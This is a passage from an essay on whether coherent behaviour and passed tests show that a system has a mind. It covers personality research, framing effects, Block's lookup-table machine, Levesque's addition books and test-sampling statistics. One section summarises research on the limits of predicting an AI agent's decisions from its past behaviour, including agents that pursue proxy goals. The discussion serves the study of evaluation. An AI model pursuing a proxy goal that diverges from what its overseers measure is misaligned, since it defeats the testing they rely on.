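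In 1979 Seymour Epstein defended traits by averaging the records people kept of their feelings and behaviour over several weeks. One day was a poor guide to another, but averages over many days correlated strongly with averages over other days, in many cases at .8 or more. Influences such as a headache or a stroke of luck affect one day and not the next, so they tend to cancel out. If single observations correlate at r, then by a standard formula averages of k comparable observations should correlate at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For Newcomb's .14 and 21 situations, this comes to about .77, so even his discouraging result is compatible with large and lasting differences between the boys.

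Research has continued to find that people's behaviour is stable on average but varies considerably from day to day. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* reports that people's weekly averages for experiences related to traits such as extraversion correlated at .93 to .96 from one week to the next. The study also attributes about half of the variation in daily behaviour, and over two thirds for some traits, to differences within a person from day to day. *How Stable, Really?*, a paper on fluctuations in personality and mood, describes similar results from William Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher, who found more variation within people than between them. Fleeson had already concluded in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) that both sides of that debate were right, the situation side about what people do at a given moment and the person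 side about long-run trends.

Averages give little support to step 1, though. When we say that Ana knows the deadline has moved, we expect her to do something about it this week, and acting sensibly on average would not meet that expectation. Mischel and his colleague Yuichi Shoda compare averaging to studying climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who knew only that could not forecast tomorrow's weather.

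### Patterns in the inconsistency

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, proposed that people are consistent in a different way, with stable profiles of the form "if this situation, then that behaviour". Their evidence came from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. Because the camp treated children with behaviour problems, the observers had many instances of aggression to record.

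To find out which situations mattered to the children, the researchers first asked children and staff to describe particular campers, and noted the qualifications they added, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". These qualifications mostly concerned whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it involved an adult or another child. On this basis they chose five situations: another child teased or provoked the child, an adult warned the child, an adult imposed a time out, another child approached the child in a friendly way, and an adult praised the child.

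For each situation, the researchers scored how far a child's behaviour departed from what was usual there. They did this for two separate sets of encounters and checked whether the child's profile of scores was the same in both. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. A second child was most aggressive in response to friendliness and about average when warned. The first child's two profiles correlated at .89 and the second's at .49.

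Across all the children, the average correlation between the two profiles was .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for friendly or helpful talk. These figures should have been close to zero if the differences between situations had been noise. But they are not very high. Even the highest, .47, leaves more than three quarters of the variation in one profile unexplained by the other, and Mischel accepts that much of what people do from one situation to the next is random fluctuation.

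People may have such profiles in mind when they think of themselves as consistent. Observers at Carleton College followed 63 students in the classroom, the dormitory, the library and elsewhere to see how conscientious they were. The students who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent across situations than the rest, but their profiles were more stable, with an average correlation near .5 compared with a trivial one for the others.

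A stable profile can also come from a single goal. Mischel imagines two people who are equally aggressive on average. One is aggressive towards those he has power over and friendly to those with power over him, and the other does the opposite. We would call the first a bully and perhaps the second a rebel, and neither behaves incoherently. The bully would be less coherent, given what he wants, if he shouted at his boss as well. Similarly, a child who copies answers in a test but doesn't steal money may care more about marks than money.

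Low correlations are also weak evidence about coherence in Sloman's sense because they measure whether people keep their rank relative to one another, and ignore whatever everyone does alike. All 51 of Newcomb's boys presumably came to meals when hungry and spoke in a language the others understood. If they had also all talked exactly the same amount at table, there would have been no ranking to correlate, however steady their behaviour was. Mischel and Shoda deliberately removed shared behaviour from their scores by subtracting what is normal for each situation. But much of what we expect of anything with a mind is shared behaviour. The personality studies refute the idea that a person will be equally honest or equally friendly everywhere, but they don't show that people act against their own beliefs and goals.

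The risk in explaining inconsistency by patterns is that, given enough situations, someone could draw up a profile for any sequence of behaviour, even a random one, and call it coherent. The camp study guards against this by comparing profiles from different encounters. A pattern is evidence of coherence only if it recurs in cases that weren't used to draw it up.

### When rewording changes the choice

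Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found an inconsistency that is harder to explain by what people want. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), they asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the first programme. A second group had the same choice, described by deaths instead of lives saved. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the first programme.

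Each person saw only one version, so no one contradicted himself. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have chosen differently had they seen the other wording. Sloman uses the same kind of counterfactual against the lookup table, and here it counts against people.

The result is robust, although the original study probably overstated its size. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with over 6,000 people in their *Many Labs* project (2014) and found a clear effect, a little over half the original size. Researchers disagree about whether the effect shows irrationality. David Mandel (2014) pointed out that people may understand "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the versions are not equivalent. In his experiments, the effect disappeared when the wording said "exactly 200". Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin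 (2016) still found the effect after removing the ambiguity.

Even if Mandel is wrong and the participants were irrational, we would still have to say that they understood the question, believed that lives were at stake and wanted fewer people to die, because otherwise their choices would not be irrational. If the second group had wanted the disease to spread, or had ticked boxes without reading, their answers would not conflict with the first group's. The error is also predictable, because people tend to avoid risk when a problem is described in terms of lives saved and to accept it when the same problem is described in terms of deaths. Someone who knows this can predict their choices better than someone who assumes they are perfectly rational.

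### Delusions, wrong change and half-held beliefs

A person with the Capgras delusion insists that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a husband or wife. The claim is implausible, and no evidence changes their mind. Some people with the delusion also don't act as if the claim were true. A man may say that his wife is an impostor but go on living with her, without calling the police or looking for his real wife. Some philosophers therefore deny that he believes what he says. Gregory Currie, for example, suggested that such people only imagine that the claim is true and mistake their imagining for belief.

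Lisa Bortolotti defends the ordinary description of delusions as beliefs in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009). She distinguishes three ways a belief can be irrational. It can fit badly with the person's other beliefs, it can lack support from evidence and resist counter-evidence, or the person can fail to act on it or give reasons for it. Delusions can be irrational in all three ways, but so can other states that everyone readily calls beliefs. Superstitious people often accept that black cats have no effect on exam results but still avoid them on the morning of an exam. Prejudiced people keep their opinions however many counterexamples they meet. Bortolotti argues that since these failings don't stop superstitions and prejudices from being beliefs, they don't stop delusions from being beliefs either. Some people with Capgras also do act on their delusion, sometimes by attacking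 the supposed impostor.

This is a good argument against any rule that a serious breach of rationality excludes belief. It is less effective against someone who asks how much of the usual pattern remains in a particular case. A man who locks the bedroom door against his "impostor" wife and asks his sister where the real one has gone shows most of the pattern. Currie's view is more attractive for a man who says his wife is an impostor when a doctor asks but otherwise behaves as he always did. Nobody doubts that both men have minds. Both know where they live, the first knows who his sister is, and the second knows what the doctor asked.

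In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981), Stephen Stich criticised Dennett's assumption that a believer is rational. Stich argued that if the intentional stance assumes ideal rationality, that assumption is false of everyone, since everyone makes mistakes in reasoning. If it assumes something less than ideal rationality, Dennett has to say how much less. He can't get the answer from evolution, because natural selection can favour a quick rule that is often wrong over a slow one that is always right.

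In one disputed case, a boy sells lemonade for twelve cents a glass, takes a quarter and hands back eleven cents instead of thirteen. If he does this every time, it isn't just a lapse. He may think that 25 minus 12 is 11, that a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that the two coins he hands back make 13. Each of these probably conflicts with something else he believes about money, so he isn't fully rational whichever one we attribute to him. Dennett replies in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981) that there may be no exact fact about which false belief the boy has. Where rationality fails, we have to explain what he does from the design stance instead.

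Stich thinks this gives up too much, because we describe mistaken people in terms of their beliefs all the time. He proposes that we ascribe beliefs by comparing people with ourselves, so we find it easy to describe mistakes we might make and hard to describe ones we can't imagine making. He is probably right about everyday practice, and Morton's account of the coffee machine supports this. But Dennett can concede this and still ask why the boy is a believer at all. Part of the answer is that the boy knows he is selling lemonade, recognizes a coin and understands that he owes change.

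Eric Schwitzgebel goes further than Dennett in allowing that there may be no fact about whether someone believes something. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), he describes Juliet, a philosophy professor who sincerely maintains, with good arguments, that the races are equal in intelligence. Yet she expects less of her Black students, and they have to do more than white students to convince her that they are bright. Schwitzgebel holds that believing something is a matter of having a group of dispositions to act, speak, think and feel in certain ways. Juliet has only some of the dispositions that go with believing that the races are equal in intelligence. He concludes that it is not quite right to say either that she believes it or that she doesn't. On his view, no hidden fact would settle the matter, just as none would settle whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

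Others prefer to say that Juliet believes in equality but has bad habits, or that she has two contradictory beliefs. The most important point for the coherence requirement is that her incoherence weakens one ascription and leaves thousands of others unaffected. It is indeterminate whether she believes that the races are equal, but she certainly believes that she is in a classroom, that the essays are due and that the student in front of her has just answered a question. On Schwitzgebel's account, a loss of coherence can make a particular belief less than fully present. The constitutive reading may therefore be true of single beliefs, even though no ordinary amount of incoherence removes a mind.

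### How little rationality is enough

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak tries to say how much coherence a believer needs, starting from the fact that people have limited time and memory. Someone who drew every consequence of her beliefs would know all of mathematics as soon as she accepted its axioms. People can't even check their beliefs for consistency by going through every combination of truth and falsehood. Just 138 independent beliefs have 2^138 combinations, and a computer that checked each one in the time light takes to cross a proton would need longer than the universe has existed.

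Cherniak proposes two weaker conditions. A believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem appropriate given what she believes and wants. If her beliefs become inconsistent, she must sometimes remove some of the inconsistency. He adds that inferences differ in difficulty, so missing an obvious one counts for more than missing an obscure one, and that what is obvious may vary between kinds of creature. But a believer can miss even an easy inference if the relevant beliefs never come to mind together. In one of his examples, a man who knows that a flame can ignite petrol strikes a match to look into a fuel tank.

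Cherniak requires a believer to make "some" of the appropriate inferences, which is very vague. If a single inference were enough, almost anything would qualify. He means more than that, but he thinks there is no exact threshold, and there is little reason to expect one. A threshold of 60 percent, for example, would mean that a person who made 61 percent of the appropriate inferences had beliefs and a person who made 59 percent had none. His conditions are more useful for comparing systems and for refuting the claim that someone who has missed an implication can't have believed the premises.

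In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalled that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis suggested that his beliefs were divided into separate fragments, each consistent, and that different fragments guided him on different occasions. This is the same type of explanation as an if-then profile, applied to beliefs. We can predict that Lewis will make sense when he thinks about the street or the railway alone, and that he will contradict himself when a question requires both.

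Davidson offered a more general reply to such cases, for instance in *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982). He held that we can recognize a belief as irrational only against a background of beliefs that make sense. Lewis's three beliefs conflict only because each is definitely about which way the street or the railway runs, and each has that content because it connected sensibly with maps, walks and the position of the sun. Suppose a man gives a different direction for Nassau Street every time we ask, sets off at random when we send him there, and never notices a conflict. We would say that he has no opinion about where the street runs, rather than a hundred contradictory ones.

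One can object that this only concerns what an observer could find out. The man might have a hundred beliefs in such disorder that nobody could ever identify them. But then it is hard to say what would make one of them the belief that the street runs east to west. Having something like a sentence to that effect in his brain wouldn't be enough, since a sentence on paper in a drawer isn't a belief of the drawer's. The sentence in his brain would have to do something, such as combine with other beliefs to produce a conclusion, a decision or at least some surprise when he saw a map. If it did those things in a range of cases, his beliefs would have some of the coherence they were supposed to lack.

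The strongest coherence condition that survives is therefore roughly that a system has a belief or goal only if that state combines with its other beliefs and goals to produce appropriate inferences or actions in some range of situations, including new ones. This must happen regularly enough for the failures to count as departures from a pattern. The range can be narrow, and the system can be inconsistent outside it. The bully, Tversky and Kahneman's participants and Lewis all meet the condition. Ana would fail it for one belief if she could only recite the new date and never use it, but would meet it for nearly all her other beliefs.

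This minimum supports the constitutive reading, since a system with no such pattern anywhere would have no beliefs or goals for us to ascribe. In a system that meets the minimum, incoherence is at most evidence against a mind, and often weak evidence, because people show so much of it. If a system's choices change when we reword a problem, for instance, that is weak evidence, since at least half of Tversky and Kahneman's participants would have done the same. It would be stronger evidence if the system could not apply an obvious consequence of what it had just said to any new case.

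The practical reading needs a different standard, because whether we can rely on someone depends on the task. A club could safely let a treasurer keep its accounts if it knew that he lied about his age but never about money, even though his honesty is inconsistent. A treasurer who consistently embezzled would be a much worse choice.

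## Why passing tests does not settle how a system will act in new cases

Step 2 of Sloman's argument concerns what a finite set of passed tests can establish about how a system will act in new cases. A club that has checked its treasurer's accounts for last year still has to rely on him next year. Similarly, the lookup table in Sloman's example fails when someone asks a question that its programmer did not anticipate. Four years earlier, the philosopher Ned Block had described a table that could answer any question put to it within an hour.

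### Block's machine

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, as opposed to being clever. He described a machine that has this capacity but, he believed, no intelligence:

1. Consider every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because a typist can produce only finitely many sequences of letters in that time.
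2. Keep the strings that read as a conversation in which the second speaker always makes sense. Block imagines a large, clever team doing this with a very large grant. To make the replies convincing, the team might write what his Aunt Bertha would say.
3. Record these strings on tape. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
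4. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is over.

Because Block's machine matches the whole conversation so far, it doesn't contradict itself. If the judge mentions his name in the first minute and asks for it in the fiftieth, the machine gets it right, since a string with the wrong name would not have counted as sensible. The tape holds a good reply to whatever the judge types, so the machine passes any test that lasts an hour or less. If Sloman's examiner had asked about a burnt omelette instead of a burnt hamburger, Block's machine would still have given a sensible reply, but Sloman's table would not.

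Block nevertheless thinks that his machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a pun, one of its programmers thought of it first. He compares the machine to a man who seems brilliant when he plays two chess grandmasters at once, but is only copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them was intelligent. He thinks his machine's processing lacks the necessary "richness", though he admits he can't say much about what that is.

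The programmers do not matter. Block adds in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident. Pruss (2024) describes a similar table that nobody programmed. If there is a fact about what a person called Alice would say at each point in a conversation, a table of those facts is possible, even if nobody knows them.

If Block is right, a system could lack a mind even if it would behave coherently for an hour whatever the judge asked. This is a problem for the view that having a mind consists only in such behaviour. The weaker claim that some coherence is necessary is unaffected, because Block's machine does behave coherently.

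A critic could reply that the machine is not reliable, since it has nothing to type in minute 61. Block answers that people have limits too, and no one could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. The critic can point out that people stop because they get bored or die, while the machine stops because nothing in it can produce the next response. But Block notes that this reply requires distinguishing the mechanism that handles language from the ones that handle memory and motivation. That is a claim about inner processing, so the critic has conceded Block's main point. Sloman would readily concede it too, since his step 3 depends on a distinction of this kind.

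### Whether the fault lies in what the machine does

In *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, Ben-Yami (2005) agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour instead of its processing. He concludes that the example supports some version of behaviourism and cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

A judge could easily expose the machine by asking what it thinks of this morning's news, because the team wrote its replies long before then. Block answers that the team could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years. But the judge could also ask whether a noise they had just heard was thunder. Crusoe would know, while the machine could only guess or make an excuse. Someone who talks well but never responds to anything around him does not behave like an ordinary speaker.

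Block would reply by giving the machine a body. He argues that senses have limited precision, so only finitely many sequences of sights, sounds and pressures can reach a person in a given time. In principle a team could list all of these too, and use the list to run a robot that acts as a person would in every situation. Ben-Yami's objection is much less persuasive against this robot, because its behaviour has no faults until the list runs out. Someone who still thinks the robot has no mind must be objecting to how it works.

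Others doubt that the example means anything at this size. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, works out what even the typing version would require. The test needs a time limit fixed in advance. If the machine stores only one reply for each point in a conversation, the judges must not compare notes, or they may notice that the same remarks always get the same replies. The machine also has to store how long each reply takes, because Aunt Bertha would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

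Then there is the number of entries. McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, which allows about 10^988 different inputs. Most of these are gibberish, so he restricts the judge mainly to the 10,000 commonest words. This leaves about 10^367 possible inputs for a single turn. The observable universe contains only about 10^185 Planck volumes, a unit far smaller than an atomic nucleus. Over fifty exchanges the number of branches comes to about 10^18,350. (McDermott prints 10^17,500, but 367 times 50 is 18,350.)

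Block had anticipated the objection that his machine would be too large to build, and estimated that an hour's test would require 10^1500 strings. He replied that he was refuting a claim about what intelligence *is*, and that a conceivable counterexample is enough for that. This is a fair defence of his conclusion, but the example is less useful to Sloman, who wanted to know whether it is risky to trust a machine that has passed our tests. We can ignore a machine larger than the universe without adding to that risk, because we could never encounter one.

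McDermott also questions whether the table would be unintelligent if it existed. He supposes that cognitive science may one day produce a program that models a human mind. Programmers often speed up a program by replacing a calculation with a stored list of its results, and McDermott suggests that applying such changes automatically to the model could produce Block's table. Anyone willing to ascribe mental states to the model should then be willing to ascribe them to the table, which would have the same intelligence but a shorter lifespan. He concludes only that we can't dismiss this possibility out of hand.

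The argument requires these changes to preserve mental states as well as outputs, but they do not preserve everything. If I work out a hundred sums and keep only a list of the answers, someone who later reads an answer off the list is not calculating.

### Adding with and without a table

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque replaces Searle's Chinese room with a Summation Room. The example helps here because everyone agrees on what counts as getting a sum right. The person inside the room cannot add. People outside pass in a list of twenty ten-digit numbers, and he has to pass back the total by following a book of instructions.

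Book A is a lookup table for the sums of twenty numbers. It has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person follows the numbers down to a single entry and copies it out. This gives the right total every time, but Levesque takes it as uncontroversial that the person is not adding. The full book would need (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, which Levesque puts at about 10^100. A partial book with 10^20 entries, roughly the most that anyone could store when Levesque was writing, would contain a randomly chosen list with a probability of only 1 in 10^180.

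Book B is a pamphlet. It contains a table with ten rows and ten columns that gives the sum of any two digits, and four short procedures:

- The first looks up two digits in the table.
- The second uses the first three times to add a single digit to a three-digit number.
- The third uses the second repeatedly to add up a column of twenty digits.
- The fourth applies the third to each column from right to left, writes down the last digit of each total and carries the rest.

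Adding twenty ten-digit numbers with Book B takes 20 × 10 × 3 = 600 lookups in a table with 100 entries. Levesque claims that a person who memorizes Book B has learned to add, even if he has never heard of numbers and thinks of the digits as meaningless shapes.

Book B takes the problem apart, solves the pieces and combines the results, and this, rather than the size of the table, separates it from Book A. Levesque also describes a Book C, which takes the same approach but repeatedly uses a device that stores the sums of all 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers. He counts this as adding too, just in base ten billion instead of base ten. With one more page, Book B would work for lists of any length, whereas Book A can't be extended at all. If the task were only to add *two* ten-digit numbers, and the person did it with a single use of the device, Levesque would not say that the person knew how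 to add.

Levesque concludes that nobody could produce the right totals for such lists except by some procedure that we would call addition. He thinks it ludicrous to suppose that a trick could produce an unrestricted conversation in Chinese, which is far more complicated than a sum. He says Turing was right that behaviour is the real issue.

This argument is convincing for addition but harder to extend to conversation. Each list of numbers has one correct total, while almost any remark has many acceptable replies, including a joke, a vague answer or a change of subject. A system can therefore get through a conversation without answering the question it was asked. In *On Our Best Behaviour* (2014), Levesque makes a related distinction between intelligent behaviour and a good imitation of it produced by tricks.

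A short general procedure can also be wrong. Suppose a printer's error makes Book B give a wrong answer whenever a column, including the carry, comes to 150 or more. Columns of twenty random digits usually come to about 100, and fewer than one random list in a thousand would contain a column as high as 150, so the faulty book would do very well in tests. But a shopkeeper who used it to add twenty prices all ending in 99 cents would get the wrong total every time, because the last column would come to 180.

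### What a run of passes shows

The faulty book could pass its tests because random tests can miss rare errors. If a system handles a share c of all cases correctly, and we draw n test cases independently and at random, it passes all of them with probability c^n. A system that handles 99 percent of cases correctly passes 300 tests with probability 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The faulty book handles more than 99.9 percent of random lists correctly, so its chance of passing 300 tests is at least 0.999^300, or about 74 percent.

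We usually have to infer the failure rate from a run of passes. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent. It is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 passes and no failures, the limit is 1 percent, which means that if the rate were higher than that, a run this good would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. We can't conclude from this alone that there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 1 percent, because that probability also depends on what we had reason to believe beforehand.

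Suppose Ana's manager, who has not read the translation program's code, tries it on 300 sentences drawn at random from last year's letters, and it translates all of them correctly. He has good evidence that it would have translated at least 99 percent of last year's sentences correctly, including thousands he never tried. But if the firm translates a hundred sentences a day, the program could still make about one mistake a day. To get equally good evidence that the error rate is at most one in a million, he would need to test three million sentences without finding a mistake.

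Both formulas apply only to the population from which the manager drew his sample. If the firm takes on a client who writes about patent law, last year's letters are weak evidence of how the program will do. The shopkeeper has the same problem with the faulty book, because lists of prices are not random lists of digits. Thirty million passes on random lists would show that failures are very rare among them, but the book could still fail on every list of prices ending in 99. An enemy who knew about the printer's error could send only such lists.

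The way people choose tests matters for the same reason. An examiner who asks the obvious questions is drawing from a small set, and a programmer can predict most of that set and store the answers. Sloman's table passes this way. Published benchmark questions can also be a poor sample for an AI system, which may have been trained on them. Random sampling doesn't depend on anyone's foresight, so a random draw from last year's letters can include an odd sentence that neither the programmer nor the manager would have thought of.

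Sloman's step 2 therefore needs a qualification. A finite set of tests can support a claim about untested cases if they come from the population that the testers sampled. It can't show that the system never fails in that population, or how often it fails in a different one. When we call someone a colleague, we expect them to cope both with more letters like last year's and with a new client.

### The case for a short conversation

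We can still judge people from short conversations. After half an hour with a job applicant, an interviewer may reasonably believe the applicant can do many things they didn't discuss. In *Can Machines Think?* (1985), Dennett defended Turing's test on similar grounds, arguing that nothing could pass it without being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things, so passing a brief but unrestricted test is good evidence of wide ability.

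To explain how a few questions could show so much, Dennett proposed a test for great cities. On a randomly chosen day, a visitor should be able to hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional athletic contest, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. A city that offers all of these almost certainly offers much else, since few places would have them otherwise, though none of them makes a city great. A small town could cheat by hiring musicians, athletes and a cook, but Dennett saw no reason why it would.

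Dennett thought it essential that the judge in a Turing test can ask about anything. He had tried CYRUS, a program from Schank's group that answered questions as if it were Cyrus Vance, the US Secretary of State. It could say whether Vance's wife had met the Israeli prime minister's wife, but when Dennett asked whether Vance had ever met a female head of state, it could not answer yes or no. In *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes questioning a chatbot that journalists had reported as passing the Turing test. When he asked how many legs a millipede has, it replied "just two" and joked about Chernobyl. When he asked about an ant, it gave an answer between two and four.

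These programs failed quickly, which shows that a short test can reveal that a system is narrow. Dennett's claim about systems that pass depends on what else could explain their success. If faking a wide range of abilities is harder than having them, passing is strong evidence that a system has them. Block's machine could conceivably pass by faking them, so a defender of the test needs to explain why we can ignore it.

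Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and that passing a test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He proposes a statistical proof instead, based on the interactive proofs of theoretical computer science, in which one party convinces another of something by answering unpredictable questions. For example, suppose I want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour. He hides them behind his back, switches them or not at random, and asks me whether he switched them. If the balls were the same colour, I could only guess, and my chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. So if I am right all twenty times, he can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference.

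Shieber treats the Turing test as an interactive proof, in which the judge's unpredictable questions test for a general capacity to converse. A system that depends on stored replies can answer only if it has stored that particular conversation. Storing every possible conversation would require a very large system, so Shieber also assumes a limit on how much information a physical system can hold.

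Calculations in Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) show how little this assumption has to rule out. He estimates that people speak at 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits of information, a bit being the information in one yes-or-no choice. At nearly 17 bits a second, the number of things a judge might have said doubles about every 0.06 seconds, reaching 2^(16.7t) after t seconds. Even if the whole universe stored one bit in every Planck volume, a table covering all of them would run out of space after 36.6 seconds. If the universe were ten times as old, and so ten times as far across in this calculation, the table would last 37.2 seconds. Allowing time for signals to travel to the stored entries and back reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would last less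 than six seconds.

This justifies ignoring a complete table in any test longer than about a minute. A smaller table might still pass if the judge asks predictable questions. Shieber says that he has answered only Block's argument, and that another argument might show that the test is insufficient. Block had suggested a few machines that are not tables. One of them imitates a person by using a description of the person's psychological mechanisms to work out what the person would do. Block thought this machine was arguably unintelligent too. Shieber finds it hard to distinguish this claim from Searle's, and reports that Block later agreed it went too far.

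Sloman objected to ascribing minds on the basis of behaviour alone. Shieber's argument is technically consistent with that objection, because it also relies on a fact about the machine's construction, namely that the machine is smaller than the universe. But we know this about every machine, so conceding Sloman's point hardly weakens the case for the test.

A more serious limitation is that ruling out a table shows only that the system uses a more compact method, which may work only for the kinds of cases we tried. The faulty copy of Book B is as compact as the correct one. Dennett's inference from a few questions to wide ability also relies on experience of which abilities go together. We know from long experience with people that someone who can explain a joke can nearly always count the legs on an ant, but we would need separate evidence that the same is true of an unfamiliar machine.

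### Predicting an agent when its environment changes

Taking the intentional stance might let us avoid the limits of sampling. If we could learn from a system's behaviour what it believes and wants, we could work out what it would do in circumstances unlike any we had seen. Three researchers at Google DeepMind have proved the extent to which this is possible in one class of cases.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, start from assumptions that make prediction easier. They assume that the AI acts as if it had a causal model of the world, a set of rules for what affects what. They also assume that this model is "grounded", meaning that it gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision in the environment where we have observed the AI, and that the AI always chooses the best decision according to its model, judged by a goal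 we can measure. We know what tends to follow from each decision, but we can't see the model. They call the AI weakly predictable in a new situation if we can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if we can rule out all but one.

In their main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Forty percent of patients have good blood pressure, and all of them recover on B but only half on A. Among the other 60 percent, a third recover whichever treatment they get. Overall, B cures 60 percent of patients and A cures 40 percent, so the AI prefers B. Now the hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug that gives them all good blood pressure.

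We cannot infer that the AI will still choose B from the fact that B did better among patients with good blood pressure. Those patients may differ from the rest in other ways, such as fitness, that also affect how they respond. The data don't show how the other 60 percent would respond if a drug changed their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that fit all the data exactly. In one, B would now cure 80 percent of patients and A 20 percent; in the other, B would cure 40 percent and A 80 percent. An AI with the first model will choose B and an AI with the second will choose A, even though their past behaviour was the same.

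The size of the uncertainty is easy to work out. Among the patients who already had good blood pressure, B cures an extra 20 percent of the whole group. The remaining 60 percent could all do better on A or all do better on B. B's advantage in the AI's model could therefore be anything from 20 − 60 = −40 points to 20 + 60 = +80 points. In a simple case like this one, their first theorem amounts to the rule that we can exclude A only if

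P(good and recovers on B) − P(good and recovers on A) > 1 − P(good),

where "good" means already having good blood pressure. If 90 percent of the patients had already had it, the same 20-point lead would have outweighed the unknown 10 percent, and we could have been sure that the AI would choose B.

Past behaviour can therefore be enough to predict an AI's decision when the new situation was already common in the old environment. Observing a grounded AI in several environments further narrows the range of decisions it might make. But if the AI learns that the causes of some variable have changed, and neither we nor it know how, another theorem shows that no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision. Knowing something about the new environment, such as how many patients there have high blood pressure, can help, though in the medical example it isn't enough to predict the decision.

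Relaxing the assumptions widens the range of possible values for B's advantage. If the AI's model of the old environment is only approximately right, the lower limit falls from −40 to −55 points for the amount of error the paper considers. If the AI is pursuing something that merely correlates with recovery, the limit falls to −64 points for a fairly close correlation, and without any known link between the two goals we can predict nothing. The paper also considers whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair, meaning that a patient from another group would have done equally well. It shows that we can never tell this from behaviour, because two AIs could behave identically and differ completely in this belief.

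These results hold for agents that fit their definitions, and how closely any actual system fits them is an open question. But the negative results hold even for a well-designed agent. The AI in the example is fully coherent, with a single model and a single goal that it always acts on. We don't know which model it has, and we couldn't find out from more observations of the same hospital. We could learn more by trying the second drug on some patients and watching what the AI does, or by finding out how it represents the causes of recovery.

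## Fatigue, slips and other failures that leave an ability intact

A failed test can mislead us as easily as a passed one. Suppose Ben counts the coins in a shop's till after a fourteen-hour shift and gets 212 when there are 213. Nobody would conclude that he doesn't understand counting. Sloman suggests that the core of a young child's understanding of number words is a memorized sequence used in certain counting activities. Ben still knows the sequence, and he still knows that each coin gets one number and that the last number is the total. He would probably get 213 if he counted again in the morning.

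To decide whether a wrong answer is evidence that someone lacks an ability, we need to know why it was wrong. A tired adult who adds up a column of figures incorrectly may get it right after a night's sleep, but a four-year-old who knows the numbers only up to twelve would still get it wrong.

### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, how they actually use it. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates this with a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim" but failed to produce it. An English speaker who understands no Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the relevant knowledge.

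People also have trouble with sentences that have clauses packed inside one another, such as "The key the man the dog bit lost was mine." Firestone attributes this difficulty to limited attention and working memory, the small store that holds things while we think about them. With a pencil, most readers can work out that the dog bit the man, the man lost the key and the key was mine. They use the same grammar as before, but they no longer have to hold the whole sentence in their heads.

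Competence is an idealization, because nobody has unlimited memory or attention. But it helps explain why one bad evening gives us little reason to stop saying that Ben can count.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the psychologist Donald Norman distinguished slips, which are errors in carrying out an intention, from mistakes, which are errors in forming one. In one of his examples, a person counting pages at a copying machine went "eight, nine, ten, jack, queen, king". The person had been playing cards recently, and a familiar sequence replaced the intended one.

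In *Human Error* (1990), James Reason added lapses, which are failures of memory. Ben has a lapse if the phone rings and he forgets whether he has already counted the coin in his hand. He intended to count each coin once and was able to, so a lapse like this is also a slip in the broad sense of an action that departs from what the agent intended and could do.

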